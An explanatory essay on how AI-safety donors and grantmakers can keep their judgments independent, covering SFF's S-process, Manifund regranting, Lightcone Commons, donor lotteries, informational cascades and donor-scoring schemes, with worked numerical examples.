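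To encourage independent decisions, Larks wrote the final choices in the 2018 review in rot13, a code that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, and invited readers to reach their own conclusions before decoding them. In the encoded passage, Larks wrote that after many years of giving to MIRI, Larks would give it nothing that year because of its secrecy, and would support the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute instead.

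Anyone can decode rot13 on a website within seconds, so it prevents only accidental reading. The rest of the review also contained enough praise and criticism for readers to guess some of the choices. There appears to be no evidence on how many readers decided before looking at the choices.

The Sanhedrin's rule that junior judges vote first is an older solution to the same problem. Suppose a panel has two junior members who are each right 70% of the time and a senior member who is right 80% of the time. If the senior member speaks first, the others do best to agree with her, and the panel is right 80% of the time. If the junior members speak first, they reveal what they know, and the senior member should change her mind when both contradict her, which makes the panel right about 83% of the time. A simultaneous written vote, decided by majority, does equally well.

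When donors publish whenever they like, nobody decides who publishes first. A widely read recommender could wait until less prominent donors have published, but people who give in December would then have less time to use her advice.

### How one enthusiast can win a grant

SFF's S-process tries to preserve disagreement when a group has to spend one budget. The name stands for "Simulation Process", and it works roughly as follows:

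1. Recommenders estimate how much good the next dollar would do at each applicant. In earlier rounds they gave the value of the first dollar, the sum beyond which money would be useless, and the shape of the curve between them.
2. They vote on which applications to discuss, and revise their figures until the last meeting ends.
3. The funder estimates in a similar way how much good it would do to let each recommender allocate more money.
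4. A program hands out the budget in small steps, which were $1,000 in earlier rounds. At each step it picks the recommender whom the funder values most, and gives the money to that recommender's best option. It then lowers the values to reflect what each has received.
5. The funder can make final adjustments.

Suppose Mia, Noor and Omar are recommenders with $100,000 each to allocate. All three think that the first dollar given to an established institute does 6 units of good, and that the value of each further dollar falls steadily, reaching zero at $900,000. Mia also knows a young researcher. She thinks the first dollar given to him does 10 units of good, and that the value of each further dollar falls to zero at $200,000. Noor and Omar think that money for him would do no good.

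| Method | Institute | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| S-process | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Average of the three opinions | $300,000 | $0 |

In the S-process, Mia gives everything to the researcher because she estimates that even her last dollar does 5 units of good there, compared with 4.7 at the institute. If the three averaged their estimates, the first dollar to the researcher would do 3.3 units of good and even the last dollar to the institute would do 4, so the researcher would get nothing.

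By Mia's estimate, giving the $100,000 to the researcher does an average of 7.5 units of good per dollar, compared with 4.3 at the institute. If Noor and Omar are right, giving it to him does none. The S-process result is therefore better if Mia has at least a 58% chance of being right, which is plausible if she has worked with the researcher and Noor and Omar have only read his application.

SFF intends this result. It describes the process as designed to "favor funding things that at least one Recommender is excited to fund". It also keeps an average in the system as an extra, artificial recommender called the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which gives every human recommender's figures equal weight. The 2025 round had six human recommenders in a Main Track and three each in tracks for freedom and fairness. These four grants came from very different combinations:

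| 2025 grant | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS, a research organization | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 |
| SecureDNA, which works on biosecurity | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 |
| FAR.AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 |

Of the 88 grants, 57 got nothing from the synthetic mean, and 30 got all their money from a single track. This doesn't prove that an average would have rejected them. The synthetic mean had only $3.58 million to allocate, and its money wasn't needed where other recommenders had already given enough. A recommender's favourite project may likewise receive nothing from that recommender if others have already given enough.

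The average has gained influence since. It allocated about 9% of the money in the 2024 round, 10% in 2025 and 16% in 2026.

Letting one enthusiast decide also risks the unilateralist's curse, because a mistake by any one of the 12 recommenders can get a harmful project funded. The recommenders may correct some of these mistakes through discussion, and the funder can cut a grant at the end.

But discussion also makes the recommenders' final figures less independent. SFF lets recommenders publish both their initial and final figures, as long as they protect colleagues who want to stay anonymous. Recommenders who did this would show outsiders how far the discussion had moved them.

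Previous grants may also influence a new round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $586,000 for Palisade, all from the Main Track. In 2025 the Main Track allotted it $477,000, the Freedom Track $441,000 and the synthetic mean $216,000. By then Palisade had another year of work to show, and most of the named recommenders were new. Some recommenders may also have taken the earlier grant as a recommendation. The published sums don't show how much each of these factors mattered.

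### Letting one person decide alone

Regranting has no panel, so a Manifund regrantor can choose a project alone and pay it within days. The Falcon Fund, led by the regrantor Marcus Abramovitch, offers $500,000, mostly in grants of $25,000 to $150,000, and aims to decide within about a week. According to Manifund, it had given $140,000 to five projects by late September 2026.

Letting a single regrantor decide on a grant helps grantees whose work is hard for outsiders to assess, because they have to convince only one person who understands it. It also makes the regrantor's mistakes harder to catch. Manifund publishes every grant, so outsiders can check regrantors' choices, but other donors can also copy a regrantor's first gift before anyone has seen results.

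SFF's fast grants, called speculation grants, offer a fuller comparison because a group of recommenders later assesses many of the same projects. One person approves a fast grant. SFF pays the difference if the recommenders settle on a larger sum, and the recipient keeps the whole grant if they settle on a smaller one. Recipients on the final 2025 list had been awarded about $7.7 million in fast grants, of which $0.6 million, or 8%, was more than the recommenders thought they should get. In 2024, the excess was $0.85 million out of $4.8 million, or 18%.

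The individuals and the recommenders thus agreed on most of the money. But this agreement overstates how well the individuals chose, because the list omits projects that got a fast grant and no later recommendation. The recommenders may also have given weight to the fast grants. The two groups disagreed in both years about one grantee, the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute. It received a fast grant of $260,000 before the 2024 recommenders settled on $53,000, and one of $235,000 before the 2025 recommenders settled on $85,000.

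### Many funders in one round

Lightcone Commons adapts the S-process for a larger group of funders. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, launched it in July 2026. In his launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, he explains that each funder and evaluator enters a "funding order", an ideal sequence for spending money on the applicants. Funders can combine their own choices with those of several evaluators, and Mowshowitz adds that they can bring their own evaluators.

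The platform splits the cost of shared choices and also addresses the problem of each funder waiting for another to pay. *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, the announcement of an earlier Lightcone programme, called this "donor-chicken". That programme recommended $9.62 million in grants that Survival and Flourishing Fund included in one of its announcements at Tallinn's request.

Habryka also wants to make it easy to defer to evaluators. Deferring saves funders time, but a funder who starts with an evaluator's ranking may never work out her own. She could enter a provisional ranking before reading the evaluations, then revise it and record which changes came from new facts and which from trust in the evaluator.

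An evaluator's 2% fee rewards attracting followers, whether or not the advice turns out to be good. Some evaluators have also been SFF recommenders. Mowshowitz served in the 2024 and 2025 rounds, Scott Alexander in 2024, and Nate Soares in 2025. If a donor hears the same opinion from both organizations, it may come from the same person.

Lightcone Commons expected its first recommendations around October 23, 2026. By November 1 it had published no results or list of grantees, though the forecasting site Manifold Markets had announced that it would receive $275,000. So there is no public evidence yet of how funders use Lightcone Commons. Lightcone planned to close a second round in mid-December and then hold one every month.

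### Donor lotteries

A donor lottery helps when a gift is too small to justify careful research. Suppose 20 donors each put $5,000 into a pool, and a random draw picks one of them to decide where the whole $100,000 goes. Each donor has a one-in-twenty chance of directing twenty times her contribution, so on average she directs as much money as she would by giving alone. If the contributions are unequal, each donor's chance is proportional to what she put in.

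The winner now has good reason to do research. Suppose an adviser is right 80% of the time, and nine separate investigations, each right 65% of the time, would raise the donor's accuracy to 88%. This improvement is worth about $400 on a $5,000 gift, which is hardly enough to pay for nine investigations. It is worth about $8,000 on a $100,000 gift, and only one person has to do the work. The winner also has enough money to join Lightcone Commons, which none of the 20 donors could do with $5,000.

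The draw doesn't guarantee independent thinking, because the winner could send the whole pool to the top name on a popular list and leave the other 19 donors' private signals unused. She can reduce this loss by asking each of them what they know before she decides. A lottery suits donors with similar aims. Someone who wants to halt AI development might see her $5,000 pay for work she opposes, although she had an equal chance of directing the others' money.

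### When a group needs contrarians

*Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism* (Smith, Sørensen and Tian, 2021) examines how people in a cascade should act if they also care about everyone who decides later. It concludes that they should still herd eventually, but less readily than if they cared only about themselves. Under certain assumptions about private signals, they should lean against the more popular choice.

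In the three-donor example, suppose signals are right 70% of the time, undecided donors follow their own, and Ada and Ben have both given. If Cora copies them, she is right 84% of the time. If she follows her own signal and everyone knows it, she is right only 70% of the time, but later donors learn something from her choice. Donors far down the line are then right about 90% of the time instead of 84%. The later donors' gains make up for her loss only once five more people have decided.

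A group benefits when a few people act on their own evidence, provided that enough others see and understand what they did. A donor who contradicts the crowd just to be different adds no information, because her choice doesn't depend on what she knows.

### Rewarding donors for being early

Smith and colleagues also found that the best reward system rewards a person when the next one imitates them. In 2023 the website GiveWiki tried something similar for charitable projects. It scored donors by their track record and gave more weight to projects that high-scoring donors had supported early. Newcomers could then find promising projects through donors who had chosen well before, even if those donors never wrote recommendation posts.

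Scoring donors on their past gifts rewards independent discovery if somebody judges the finished work without knowing who paid for it. If a project instead counts as a success when it attracts more money later, donors can raise their scores by guessing what large funders will like. Public scores can also start a cascade. Once everyone can see which donors score best, people take those donors' next gifts more seriously, even when the donors know little about the new project. Others can then earn credit by copying them quickly.

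Luck is also hard to separate from skill when donors have made few gifts. If 100 donors each pick five projects at random and 30% of all projects are good, about three of them will pick at least four good projects. Those donors would look like experts, and the site would give their next choices the most weight.

GiveWiki doesn't appear among the funders and platforms in Manifund's November 2026 digest, so it probably did not become an important source of money for AI safety. No one appears to have published a test of whether its high-scoring donors later chose better projects than other people.

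### Splitting a gift

A small donor can apply the same idea without a platform. With $5,000 to give, she might send $4,000 to an organization that a trusted adviser recommends and $1,000 to a project she knows personally. If the adviser's choice has an 80% chance of being good and her own has a 65% chance, the expected amount going to good choices is about $150 less than if she followed the adviser completely.

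She could avoid this loss by publishing her notes on the project instead. A split therefore makes most sense if the project needs her $1,000 to start, or if other donors would take her notes more seriously once she had donated. She should say which part of the gift is based on her own knowledge, since outsiders will otherwise read both parts as independent endorsements.

Splitting also gives her a record to compare with the adviser's, but that record builds slowly. She would need several dozen gifts with known results to tell reliably whether she was right 65% or 80% of the time.
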